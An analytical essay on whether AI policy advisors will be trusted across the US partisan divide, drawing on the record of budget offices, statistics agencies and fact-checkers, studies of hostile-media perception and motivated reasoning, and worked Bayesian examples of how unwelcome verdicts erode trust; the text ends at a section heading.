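# Whether AI Policy Advisors Will Be Trusted by Both Political Sides, Judged from the Record of Neutral Arbiters

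## Neutral arbiters, AI advisors and what trust in them means

Democracies hand some factual questions to bodies that belong to no party. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill will cost, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the unemployed, fact-checking organisations rate politicians' claims, and scientific academies and health agencies weigh the evidence on a drug or a pollutant. Their founders wanted people who disagreed about policy to at least start from the same figures. Trust in many of these bodies has since split by party. Voters and officials now put the same sort of question to AI systems, and it is unclear whether trust in those systems will split too. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which may be an unusually hard case because two parties oppose each other on nearly every issue.

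A neutral arbiter is a body whose task is to answer disputed factual questions for rival sides without serving any of them. Because the task defines it, a statistics office that leans to one side is still a neutral arbiter. Official bodies that estimate the cost of laws or measure the economy are also called scorekeepers. A verdict is a published finding that helps one side's case and hurts another's. Most of what arbiters publish is routine, but timing can turn a routine number into a verdict. The monthly inflation rate is routine in a quiet year, but it is a verdict when it comes out three weeks before an election about prices.

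An AI advisor is an AI system that a voter, an official or a legislature consults on what a policy would do or which policy to choose. The Congressional Budget Office addresses only the first question and makes no recommendations, while a chatbot will often address both in one conversation. An AI advisor does not have to be neutral, since a party can build one for its own use.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

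Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a source without checking its answer. Trustworthiness is whether the source deserves that reliance. Legitimacy is people's acceptance of the source's right to give the answer, even when the answer hurts them. A source can have one of these and lack another, though people often use the words interchangeably.

A neutral arbiter can be accurate and still be disbelieved by a large part of the public. After the 2020 presidential election, officials in Georgia counted about five million ballots three times, once entirely by hand, and each time found that Joe Biden had won the state. Donald Trump kept calling the result fraudulent, and in national polls over the following years most Republicans said that Biden had not legitimately won the presidency.

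Greece's statistics office, by contrast, produced figures that were wrong in its government's favor, and other governments accepted them. It reported budget deficits low enough for the euro, and the other member governments let the country join in 2001. Three years later the European Union's statistical agency found that the deficit had been over the limit in 1999, the year on which those governments had based their decision.

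Legitimacy is easiest to see in a court. In December 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped the recount of Florida's presidential votes, which gave George W. Bush the presidency. Al Gore said publicly that he strongly disagreed with the decision but accepted it. He could believe the judges had the authority to settle the question without believing they were right, or even fair. Courts get that authority from a constitution, while fact-checkers have to earn something like it, and nobody has yet given it to a chatbot.

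Psychologists make a similar distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people can distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't. People infer trustworthiness from limited cues, and engineers cannot program that inference. For example, studies have found mixed results on whether showing users how a system reached its answer raises their trust.

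The same review separates what people say about an AI system from what they do with it. In one cross-cultural study it covers, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. The partisan gap, which is the difference in trust between supporters of rival parties in percentage points, could therefore depend on how trust is measured. It could be wide in a poll on whether people trust a chatbot and narrow in an experiment on whether they follow its advice.

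Everett and colleagues also distinguish trust in a system's performance (does it get the answer right?) from moral trust (is it honest, and does it mean well?). Partisan suspicion probably affects mostly moral trust. Someone who thinks a budget office serves the other party may still accept its economists' arithmetic. Some philosophers object that moral trust in a machine makes no sense, because trust requires good will from whoever is trusted and software has none. They may be right, but people seem to extend moral trust to machines anyway, which is enough for predicting how voters will behave. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

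Other researchers study when people *should* rely on AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others, and increasingly on AI systems that gather and pass on knowledge. It argues that such systems should be demonstrably competent and open to falsification, and should have the habits of a good inquirer. These are standards of trustworthiness, and half the electorate might still not believe an advisor that met them all.

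### Three jobs for an AI advisor

The most modest role for an AI advisor is answering voters' questions. A voter who asks what a tariff would do to prices can ignore the answer or ask another system. No one else sees the exchange unless the voter posts it, so a political party has little opportunity to attack any single answer. But it can still attack the system, which may give similar answers to millions of people.

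Briefing officials is different, because an AI's answer can inform a decision under somebody else's name. In 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an intelligence report alleged that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, according to a letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026). An officer who reads such a report trusts its author and has no reason to consider whether to trust the AI.

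Issuing official estimates is the role closest to that of the old scorekeepers. An AI system would estimate the cost of a bill or produce the forecast behind a budget, and all sides would have to argue from that number. Legitimacy matters most in this role because the losing side cannot turn to another source. Some governments are already close to giving AI this role. US agencies use AI in writing regulations, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that their decisions could become harder to explain and defend. By contrast, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) found that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the press.

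### Leaders who asked

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he regularly consulted AI tools such as ChatGPT for "another opinion". The best-known reply, from Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, supplied the headline of UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Kristersson's spokesperson answered that he put no sensitive information into the tools, which addresses security but not Dignum's complaint about legitimacy.

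The American case is larger and has caused more anger. On 1 October 2026 TIME magazine reported that Trump had spent hours in the White House in December 2025 putting questions to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) reports that he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized him a few weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes.

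Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October. They argued that official prompts and the answers are presidential records, which the law requires the White House to keep, whether the chatbot is Grok, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) described the demand as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. They won it the following week.

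That letter makes three complaints. Raskin and Garcia questioned the technology's trustworthiness by calling it error-prone. They attacked the advisor's owner and character by calling Grok a "Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot", alluding to its past antisemitic output. They also objected that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before using force, which would be a valid objection even if Grok's answer were entirely true. They do not seem to have thought the forecast far off, since they themselves wrote that exiled Venezuelans in the United States had celebrated the arrest.

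Grok also had critics outside Congress. In February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 civic groups sent the government's budget office its third letter on the subject, urging it to remove the chatbot from federal agencies and citing failures of "accuracy, neutrality, and safety". Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that government use of Grok has still grown, and that the health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office all use it to some degree.

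Three weeks after the letter, the Democrats had an awkward case of their own. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, had built Caucus Pulse, doing most of the work with Anthropic's Claude. The program downloaded 114,647 posts by lawmakers and journalists over about six weeks, tracked factions in the party and drafted lines for Jeffries to use. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, it produced a memo advising Jeffries to pursue hearings on the technology "rather than a bill". The memo also suggested that he not echo the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he had not known of the program and had never used its material. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that several experts saw no real conflict in using AI while writing rules for it, provided that offices are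 open about using it.

Politicians tend not to disclose their use of AI. Nearly one in ten motions in the Swedish parliament over the last parliamentary year, about 300, contained AI-written text, and no politician disclosed it, according to a Chalmers University of Technology study described in Delaryd's *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (2026). Four years earlier there had been only a handful, according to Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026). Using AI to draft a motion differs from taking its advice on what to propose, but politicians who keep quiet about the drafting have at least as much reason to keep quiet about the advice, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

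### The argument from precedent

These episodes are too few and too recent to show where trust in AI advisors will settle. The case for expecting a split rests mainly on what happened to earlier arbiters, and it has five premises:

1. Arbiters lose trust among the side their verdicts hurt.
2. AI advisors will give, or seem to give, verdicts that hurt one side more.
3. People discount an AI they think partisan as they discount a human body they think partisan.
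4. Nothing peculiar to AI breaks the pattern.
5. No workable design prevents it.

The conclusion is that trust in AI advisors will split by party, as trust in earlier arbiters did. This concerns only trust, so the argument could still hold even if an advisor were right every time.

Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of proposals from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a short version of the first three premises. In many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour. While that is unknown, rival groups might agree to give the methods real weight. Once the answers are out, people who do not want to give up their opinions have a reason to deny that the AI is reliable.

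Premise 1 requires that unwelcome verdicts themselves cause a lasting loss of trust, so the decline cannot come wholly from party leaders' attacks, a general loss of faith in institutions, or real errors by the arbiter. Even then, a partisan gap does not necessarily follow. Suppose, for illustration, that each verdict lowers trust in an arbiter by two points on the side it hurts and has no effect on the other. If ten verdicts hurt each side five times, trust falls ten points on both sides and no new gap opens. If eight hurt one side and two hurt the other, trust falls sixteen points on the first side and four on the second, which opens a gap of twelve.

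That is why premise 2 is about hurting one side *more*. Any of several things would make it true. An AI system might have a measurable political lean. Users might see a lean where there is none, perhaps because of who owns the system. Or the evidence on current disputes might favour one party more often, so that an accurate advisor gives unequal verdicts. Premise 2 would be false if an advisor hurt both sides about equally and both sides saw it that way, or if it declined to give verdicts at all.

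Premise 3 holds only if users judge a machine roughly as they judge an institution with people in it, and they might not. They could see an AI system as a kind of calculator, with no political side, and go on believing it after an answer they dislike. They could also call it biased but keep following its advice because it is quick and free, in which case a partisan gap in trust would appear in polls but barely in behaviour. Existing differences between the parties in trust in AI don't show whether the premise holds, since they may have nothing to do with the verdicts AI systems give.

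Premise 4 is a universal negative, so one good counterexample would refute it. Forethought offers some candidates. Researchers can control what an AI system has seen, so they can test it repeatedly on questions whose answers it has not seen, which is very hard to do with a panel of economists. AI could also make thorough investigation so easy that overwhelming evidence becomes available on questions that are now unresolved. One can add that a chatbot will answer a sceptic's objections for an hour, and that all sides might accept an answer on which rival systems agree. Premise 4 holds only if none of this is enough, or if other peculiarities of AI, such as private ownership, cancel it out.

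Premise 5 depends heavily on the word "workable". A chatbot that never told anyone anything unwelcome might keep everybody's trust, but it would be useless as an advisor. A workable design has to continue giving verdicts while keeping the partisan gap small, and some company or government has to be willing to adopt it and leave it alone when the answers become inconvenient. Premise 5 is true if every design fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Forethought proposes building good tools before anyone knows what they will say on controversial topics, and letting people go on the record as trusting them. For premise 5 to hold against that proposal, enough of those people would have to withdraw their trust once the answers went against them.

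## How an unwelcome verdict lowers trust in its source

The argument from precedent assumes that arbiters lose trust among the side their verdicts hurt. People might distrust an arbiter after such a verdict for at least four reasons. They may judge the verdict by whether they want it to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They may find the verdict so implausible that they think the arbiter is more likely to be biased than right. Their party's leaders may have told them that the arbiter works for the other side. Or they may have noticed that the arbiter really is biased. The assumption depends mostly on motivated reasoning and implausibility, because those are the only cases in which an honest verdict lowers trust by itself.

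### One broadcast, two hostile audiences

In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of these, 68 had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

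The pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the programmes favoured the other. The pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students recalled 16% and 57%. The gap in perceived bias remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences in recall. They argue that viewers who believe the truth lies entirely on one side will consider a balanced report unfair, and that the two sides also disagree about how balanced the report was.

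The neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two camps. Neutral students overall averaged 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' average, but this may not mean that the pro-Israeli students were nearer the truth.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Vallone and colleagues had earlier telephoned 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 presidential election, and 66% of them said the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% said it ran against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles, and found no general tendency to see the articles as hostile. Few of these supporters felt strongly about either man, and the campaign was over. People are probably just as indifferent to most of what a statistics office publishes.

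The Beirut study is often the starting point for explaining distrust of neutral bodies, and it predicted similar complaints against referees and labour arbitrators. But it supports only part of the premise. The students rated one set of programmes once, so the study cannot show a lasting loss of trust. It also found that both sides felt aggrieved, and equal losses of trust would not create a partisan gap.

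### Wanting a different answer

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusion they want, but only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable. When a verdict is unwelcome, they therefore look for flaws, and it is easy to question the character of the source.

In an earlier experiment that Vallone and colleagues describe, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same pair of studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Both groups could see the methodological weaknesses, but used them to dismiss a result only when it went against their own view. They ended up further apart than they had started. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found a similar pattern in 2006 with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Their participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with,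 and used much of that time to think of objections. Politically knowledgeable participants did this most.

If motivated reasoning is the main cause, trust should fall after any verdict that people dislike, even one they fully expected. An accurate record would not protect an arbiter much, because a motivated critic can usually find fault with it. Distrust should shrink when people have a strong reason to be right, such as money at stake.

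### Inferring bias from an implausible answer

The second explanation does not assume wishful thinking, as a small example shows. An arbiter announces whether a bill will raise the deficit. The arbiter is honest with probability 0.8, and an honest arbiter is right 90% of the time. It is biased with probability 0.2, and a biased arbiter says that every bill will raise the deficit. Citizens A and B both know this and disagree only about the bill. A thinks the probability that it will raise the deficit is 0.2, and B thinks it is 0.8. A citizen's trust is the probability they assign to the arbiter being honest.

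The arbiter says that the bill raises the deficit. A works out how likely an honest arbiter was to say so. It could be reporting a real increase correctly (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) or reporting one by mistake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), which makes 0.26 altogether. A biased arbiter was certain to say it. A therefore compares two possibilities:

- The arbiter is honest and said this: 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208.
- The arbiter is biased and said this: 0.2 × 1 = 0.200.

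A's trust is now 0.208 ÷ 0.408, or about 0.51. B thought an honest arbiter had a 0.74 chance of giving this verdict (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so B's trust falls only to 0.592 ÷ (0.592 + 0.200), or about 0.75.

Suppose the arbiter then says the same about more bills, each independent of the others, and A and B start with the same opposed expectations each time.

| Verdicts that a bill raises the deficit | A's trust | B's trust | Gap in points |
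|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One | 0.51 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Two | 0.21 | 0.69 | 47 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.62 | 55 |
| Four | 0.02 | 0.55 | 53 |

Both citizens reasoned correctly and began with the same trust in the arbiter. Their trust diverged only because they had different expectations about the bills. Those expectations may come from wishful thinking, since A may give a bill good odds because A's party wrote it. B's trust also falls with each verdict, because even B expects an honest arbiter to clear a bill now and then. After the third verdict, the gap between their levels of trust starts to narrow because A has almost no trust left to lose.

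The first verdict lowers A's trust in the arbiter, but it also persuades A. If the bill does raise the deficit, the chance of hearing this verdict was 0.92 (0.8 × 0.9 from an honest arbiter plus 0.2 from a biased one). If it does not, the chance was 0.28 (0.8 × 0.1 plus 0.2). A's belief that the bill raises the deficit becomes (0.2 × 0.92) ÷ (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.28), or about 0.45, up from 0.20. B's rises from 0.80 to about 0.93. The two are now 48 points apart on the bill instead of 60, and 24 points apart on the arbiter instead of zero. A's opinion of the bill moved further than B's, although a poll about the arbiter would make it seem that the verdict had failed with A. This may help explain why corrections can work on people who distrust fact-checkers.

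The persuasion doesn't last if the verdicts keep favoring the same side. The second verdict raises A's belief about the second bill only to about 0.30. It also lowers A's belief about the first bill from 0.45 back to 0.30, because A now finds the source less credible.

A biased arbiter in this example never says that a bill leaves the deficit alone, so one such verdict would prove the arbiter's honesty to both A and B and raise their trust to 1. That is unrealistically generous. If a biased arbiter instead says this of one bill in twenty, two unwelcome verdicts lower A's trust to about 0.23, and one verdict the other way raises it to about 0.82, slightly above where it began. B would also take that verdict as evidence of honesty, even though B finds it implausible.

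Ordinary readers follow similar logic when they take a statement more seriously because it goes against the speaker's side. Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) defends this practice for claims that readers cannot check directly, giving the example of a conservative policy institute arguing for a carbon tax. Loi adds that an unexpected position proves little unless it is authentic and the speaker gives something up by taking it, since conceding a point is also a known persuasion technique. An arbiter that wanted to look balanced could alternate between favoring one side and the other. Once people suspected this, they would learn little from a verdict against its supposed side.

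### Why the gap might last

An honest arbiter whose verdicts sometimes favor one side and sometimes the other would eventually earn the trust of both citizens in the example. A lasting split in trust therefore needs some further cause, and economists have shown that a small one can be enough.

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) starts from the fact that people often never learn the truth about a disputed question. They therefore judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with what their own reasoning and experience suggest. In the model, this reasoning is slightly biased, but people believe it is unbiased and are otherwise rational.

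A simple case shows how the error grows. Suppose a conservative's own conclusions about policy have a correlation of 0.10 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative position, and that she assumes the second figure is zero. She follows two sources:

- The neutral source has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and none with either party's position. Its reports will correlate with her conclusions at 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06.
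- The conservative source has a correlation of only 0.4 with the truth but 0.8 with the conservative position. Its reports will correlate with her conclusions at 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08.

She attributes all of this agreement to accuracy, so she divides each figure by 0.10. This gives an accuracy of 0.6 for the neutral source, which is right, and 0.8 for the conservative source, which is double the true value. A liberal with an equal bias in the other direction gets 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 for the conservative source and thinks it worthless. A slight difference in how the two people reason leads to a very large difference in whom they trust.

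The conservative also comes to trust the neutral source less. She notices that her conclusions lean towards the conservative position. Since she rules out any bias of her own, she infers that the truth leans that way too, with a correlation of 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. A source whose reports lean neither way then seems to her to slant left. The same small error could have produced the Beirut students' complaints.

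How much a bias distorts trust depends on its size relative to the accuracy of a person's own reasoning. Few voters have first-hand knowledge of what a tax change does to the deficit, so on budget questions even a slight bias could distort their trust a great deal. Gentzkow and colleagues also found that when everyone relies on one unbiased source, disagreement generally stays small even among biased people. It can become large once slanted sources enter the market, and getting news from more varied sources doesn't necessarily reduce it. This suggests that an arbiter without rivals may limit public disagreement better than an equally accurate one with partisan competitors.

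*Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) proposes a different mistake, called pre-screening. People use a statement to revise their view of an expert's credibility, then use that revised credibility to weigh the same statement, which counts the evidence twice. In the deficit example, A would first cut trust in the arbiter from 0.80 to 0.51, then use the lower figure to weigh the verdict. A's belief about the bill would rise to 0.30 instead of 0.45, and B's to 0.92. They would then be 61 points apart on the bill, about as far as when they started, and would now disagree about the arbiter too. In an earlier draft of the paper, Hsiaw and Cheng predicted that first impressions of an expert's credibility would have lasting effects and that too little trust would be hard to undo. If they are right, a new arbiter's first few controversial answers matter more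 than later ones.

Lasting disagreement may not require even these small errors. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that people who update their beliefs correctly can keep disagreeing, despite plentiful public information, if they start with different views about how biased that information is. In the deficit example, A and B agreed about what a biased arbiter would do. Real partisans often suspect opposite biases, so a verdict that raises one side's trust in the arbiter can lower the other's.

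This gives any source that wants to be trusted an incentive to tell people what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, point out that consumers who are unsure of a news outlet's quality will rate it more highly when its reports match their expectations, so an outlet can build a reputation for accuracy by slanting its reports towards its customers' beliefs. The incentive is weaker where people later find out what was true, as they do with a forecast of next year's deficit but not with a claim about what would have happened without a tax cut.

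### Party leaders and real bias

Many people who distrust an arbiter have never read one of its findings. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most citizens accept or reject political claims partly according to signals from politicians they identify with, rather than weighing the claims on their merits. People who follow politics closely pick up more of these signals. By his account, attentive liberals turned against the Vietnam War as liberal leaders did, while attentive conservatives continued to support it.

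Zaller's theory implies that trust in an arbiter will split when leaders attack it, whether or not the verdict was surprising, and that even people who never heard the verdict will take sides. It also implies that an unwelcome verdict will do little damage if leaders on the losing side accept it. In practice, the attack and the verdict often both lower trust. Suppose A's party leader has already lowered A's trust in the deficit arbiter from 0.80 to 0.50. One unwelcome verdict then lowers it to about 0.21. Without the leader's attack, it would have taken two such verdicts to lower A's trust that far.

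The remaining possibility is that the critics are right. The Greek statistics office deserved to lose trust once the European Union's statistical agency found that its deficit figures were wrong. When people notice real bias, trust should also fall among those the verdicts helped, at least if they care about accuracy, and it should recover after genuine reform. People can also react to evidence of bias that falls short of proof. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) examines posts by 98,000 scientists on Twitter from 2016 to 2022, finds a good deal of varied political expression, and treats it as damaging to scientists' credibility. A reader who cannot check a scientist's results may reasonably take political posts into account, though they don't prove that the results are slanted.

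A decline in trust does not by itself show whether an arbiter is biased. In the deficit example, A's trust falls to 0.21 after two verdicts whether or not the arbiter is honest. If the arbiter is biased, A has found this out sooner than B. We can tell which citizen was right only by checking the verdicts against what happened.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Whose trust falls | What should restore it |
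|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People who dislike the verdict, even if they expected it | A strong reason to be accurate |
| Inference from an implausible verdict | People who found it implausible, even if they had no stake in it | Verdicts against the arbiter's supposed side, or outcomes that anyone can check |
| Cues from party leaders | Followers who hear the attack, even if they never saw the verdict | Leaders on the losing side who accept the verdict |
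| Real bias, correctly noticed | People who check, including those whom the verdicts helped | Removing the bias |

In ordinary political data these predictions are hard to separate, because the people who dislike a verdict are mostly the same people who find it implausible and whose leaders attack it. Climate change is the standard example. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a main cause of it, and many researchers attribute this difference to motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath reviewed the evidence in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) and argue that it is equally consistent with citizens trying to be accurate but differing in what evidence they consider credible.

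Even behaviour that looks plainly irrational may not settle the matter. Some voters come to like a candidate *more* after hearing something bad about him. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, built a model in which rational voters can do this when they suspect the source of trying to mislead them. (It cannot happen in the deficit example, where even a distrusted verdict never counts as evidence for the opposite conclusion.)

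Well-informed people are often the most suspicious. In the Beirut study, students on both sides who rated their own knowledge highly saw more bias against their side. That fits motivated reasoning, since knowledgeable people are better at finding objections. It also fits rational inference, since they have more to compare the coverage with, and Vallone and colleagues lean towards this second explanation. Zaller's theory would predict the same pattern.

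A better test separates what people hope from what they expect. Someone may support a tax cut while expecting it to raise the deficit. If a budget office confirms that expectation and the supporter's trust in the office still falls, motivated reasoning is the more likely cause. If trust falls among people who are surprised by the estimate but don't care about the tax, inference is more likely. The Beirut study has one result of this kind. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage would make 68% of neutral viewers more negative towards Israel, while pro-Arab students put the figure at only 37%. Each group expected neutral viewers to move in the direction it did not want, which fits poorly with the idea that partisans simply see what they wish to see.

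Both explanations predict that an arbiter will lose one side's trust after a run of verdicts against it, so the premise that arbiters lose trust on the side they hurt doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The choice of remedy does, because publishing an arbiter's record of past forecasts could win back people who are drawing honest inferences about it, but would do much less for people who dislike its answers. Experiments that label an AI as partisan are ambiguous in the same way, since a person who then ignores its advice may be acting out of loyalty or reasonable caution.

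### Why a like-minded advisor can be worth more

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) shows that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice should seek out advisors who share their leanings rather than neutral ones. This result does not depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on his model and makes the reason easy to see. Suppose a project is worth 6 to a leader, plus an unknown amount that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and +10. Without advice, she goes ahead and gains 6 on average. She can consult an advisor who knows the amount but will say only "do it" or "don't".

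A neutral advisor, who starts with no leaning for or against the project, says "don't" whenever the unknown amount is negative. In those cases the amount averages −5, which still leaves the leader 1 ahead, so she carries on. Since neutral advice never changes her decision, it has no value to her.

An advisor who shares her enthusiasm says "don't" only when the unknown amount is below −6. The amount then averages −8, and she would expect to lose 2 by going ahead, so she drops the project. Avoiding that loss one time in five makes the advice worth 0.4 on average. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the same idea to foreign policy, where a warning from an advisor who normally favours an operation can alert a leader to a danger when a neutral advisor's warning would not.

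A voter could choose a partisan AI advisor for the same reason, without wanting flattery, but the choice may still have bad side effects. Like-minded advisors mostly confirm what their clients already thought. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) shows that this can polarise opinion and, if information takes money or effort to get, let a mistaken belief persist indefinitely. An advisor who shares a client's politics may also be poorly informed. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally, a better informed but more biased advisor, or both. As the informed advisor's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the ally, because that keeps the informed advisor truthful. The leader replaces the informed advisor only if the bias grows further.

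Leaders also use advice to persuade others. In Letterie and Swank's model, a leader who needs parliament's approval may do better with an advisor whose views are closer to the median member's, because that advisor's recommendation is more likely to win the member's vote. She can keep an advisor who shares her own views if the members are only mildly opposed, but if they are strongly opposed, she has to give up some useful private advice to gain public credibility. A politician might sensibly consult a partisan chatbot privately and cite the Congressional Budget Office when trying to persuade other legislators.

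The case for like-minded advice depends on the advice being a simple yes or no. The neutral advisor was useless to the leader only because his answer reflected his own priorities. If he had honestly told her the unknown amount, she could have added her own 6 and decided for herself, and an opponent of the project could have done the same with their own figure. An arbiter that publishes an estimate and leaves the recommendation to others can therefore be useful to both sides, provided that both believe the estimate.

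## Fact-checkers and the charge of unequal verdicts

A statistics office can go for months without embarrassing a politician, but nearly everything fact-checkers publish is a verdict on whether a claim is false. In the United States, more of the harsh verdicts fall on Republicans. Most Republicans think the checkers are biased, while a good deal of research suggests that people on the right spread more false claims. The checkers could be biased even if that research is right.

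### How a fact-check is made

Journalists at a Florida newspaper founded PolitiFact in 2007. Its reporters look through speeches, advertisements and social media posts for claims that evidence can settle and that an ordinary listener might doubt. The reporter asks the speaker for evidence, consults primary documents and public data, and interviews experts. The reporter then proposes one of six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both false and ridiculous, and three editors vote on the rating.

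Bias can enter at each of these steps. A reporter may consult experts who lean one way. Editors may rate one party's statements on their literal meaning and the other party's on the misleading impression they leave. But the choice of claims leaves the most room for bias, because a debate contains dozens of checkable statements and editors have no fixed rule for picking among them. Reporters check what sounds wrong to them, so they may miss false claims that fit their own beliefs.

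Suppose that politicians from each of two parties make 1,000 checkable claims in a year, 100 of them false, and that fact-checkers have time to check 100 claims from each party. If they notice the first party's false claims more easily, they might check 60 of those and only 30 of the second party's, with true claims making up the rest. Every rating would be correct, so an audit of the ratings would find nothing wrong. But 60% of the first party's checked claims would be rated false and 30% of the second party's, when the real figure is 10% for both. Fact-checkers who wanted to look fair could also hide a real difference between the parties by choosing claims so that each party received the same number of "false" ratings.

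PolitiFact publishes a scorecard of its ratings for each politician, but it doesn't choose claims at random, so the totals can't measure how often a politician says false things. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, made its own count and found that PolitiFact had rated Donald Trump 297 times in 2017 and 2018, and that 209 of the ratings were Mostly False or worse. NewsBusters' *PolitiFact Angrily Obsesses Over Trump on 'Fact Checks,' Goes Soft on Biden* (2020) presents the count as evidence of a tilt. But any fact-checker would concentrate on a sitting president, and the count alone can't show that any rating was wrong.

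One way to look for errors is to see whether fact-checkers agree with one another. Chloe Lim, in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. Their agreement on those statements was 0.52, low by social science standards, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two teams mostly agreed about outright falsehoods but often differed over claims in the middle of their rating scales.

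A later comparison found much more agreement. Sian Lee and colleagues matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked and, after setting aside small differences in rating, found only one real conflict (*"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, 2023). But Snopes spends much of its time on rumours and hoaxes, which are easier to judge than a politician's half-truth about taxes, and ignoring small differences removes the kind of disagreement that Lim found. Fact-checkers seem reliable on plain falsehoods but less reliable on other claims.

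Agreement among fact-checkers also can't rule out a bias they all share. Most of them are journalists, and in a 2022 survey of American journalists by Lars Willnat and colleagues, 36% called themselves Democrats and 3.4% Republicans. Fact-checkers answer that they commit to rules. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main association, sign a code that requires them to be nonpartisan and to disclose their sources, methods and funding. The code makes bad ratings easier to catch, but it can't do much about claims that no one thought worth checking.

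### The party split in trust

In early 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides or tend to favour one. Seventy per cent of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said fact-checkers tend to favour one side (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*). Independents split the same way according to the party they leaned towards.

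In the same survey, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said that news organisations in general favour one side. Republicans therefore thought better of fact-checkers than of the news media, but Democrats thought much better of them, so the gap between the parties was wider for fact-checkers. Both parties gave fact-checkers some credit for fairness, but the party that their verdicts hurt less gave them more.

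Pew does not appear to have asked the question again. In a related 2020 Pew survey, 73% of Democrats approved of social media companies labelling officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 71% of Republicans disapproved, according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020). The nearest recent survey, from December 2025, is about journalists. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are much more confident than Republicans* reports a continuing partisan split over whether journalists act in the public's interest. A partisan gap over fact-checkers very probably persists, but its current size is unknown.

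These surveys also can't show that verdicts caused the split. By 2019 Trump had been attacking the press for years, and Republicans who had never read a fact-check could have learned from him to distrust fact-checkers.

### Biased checkers or worse claims?
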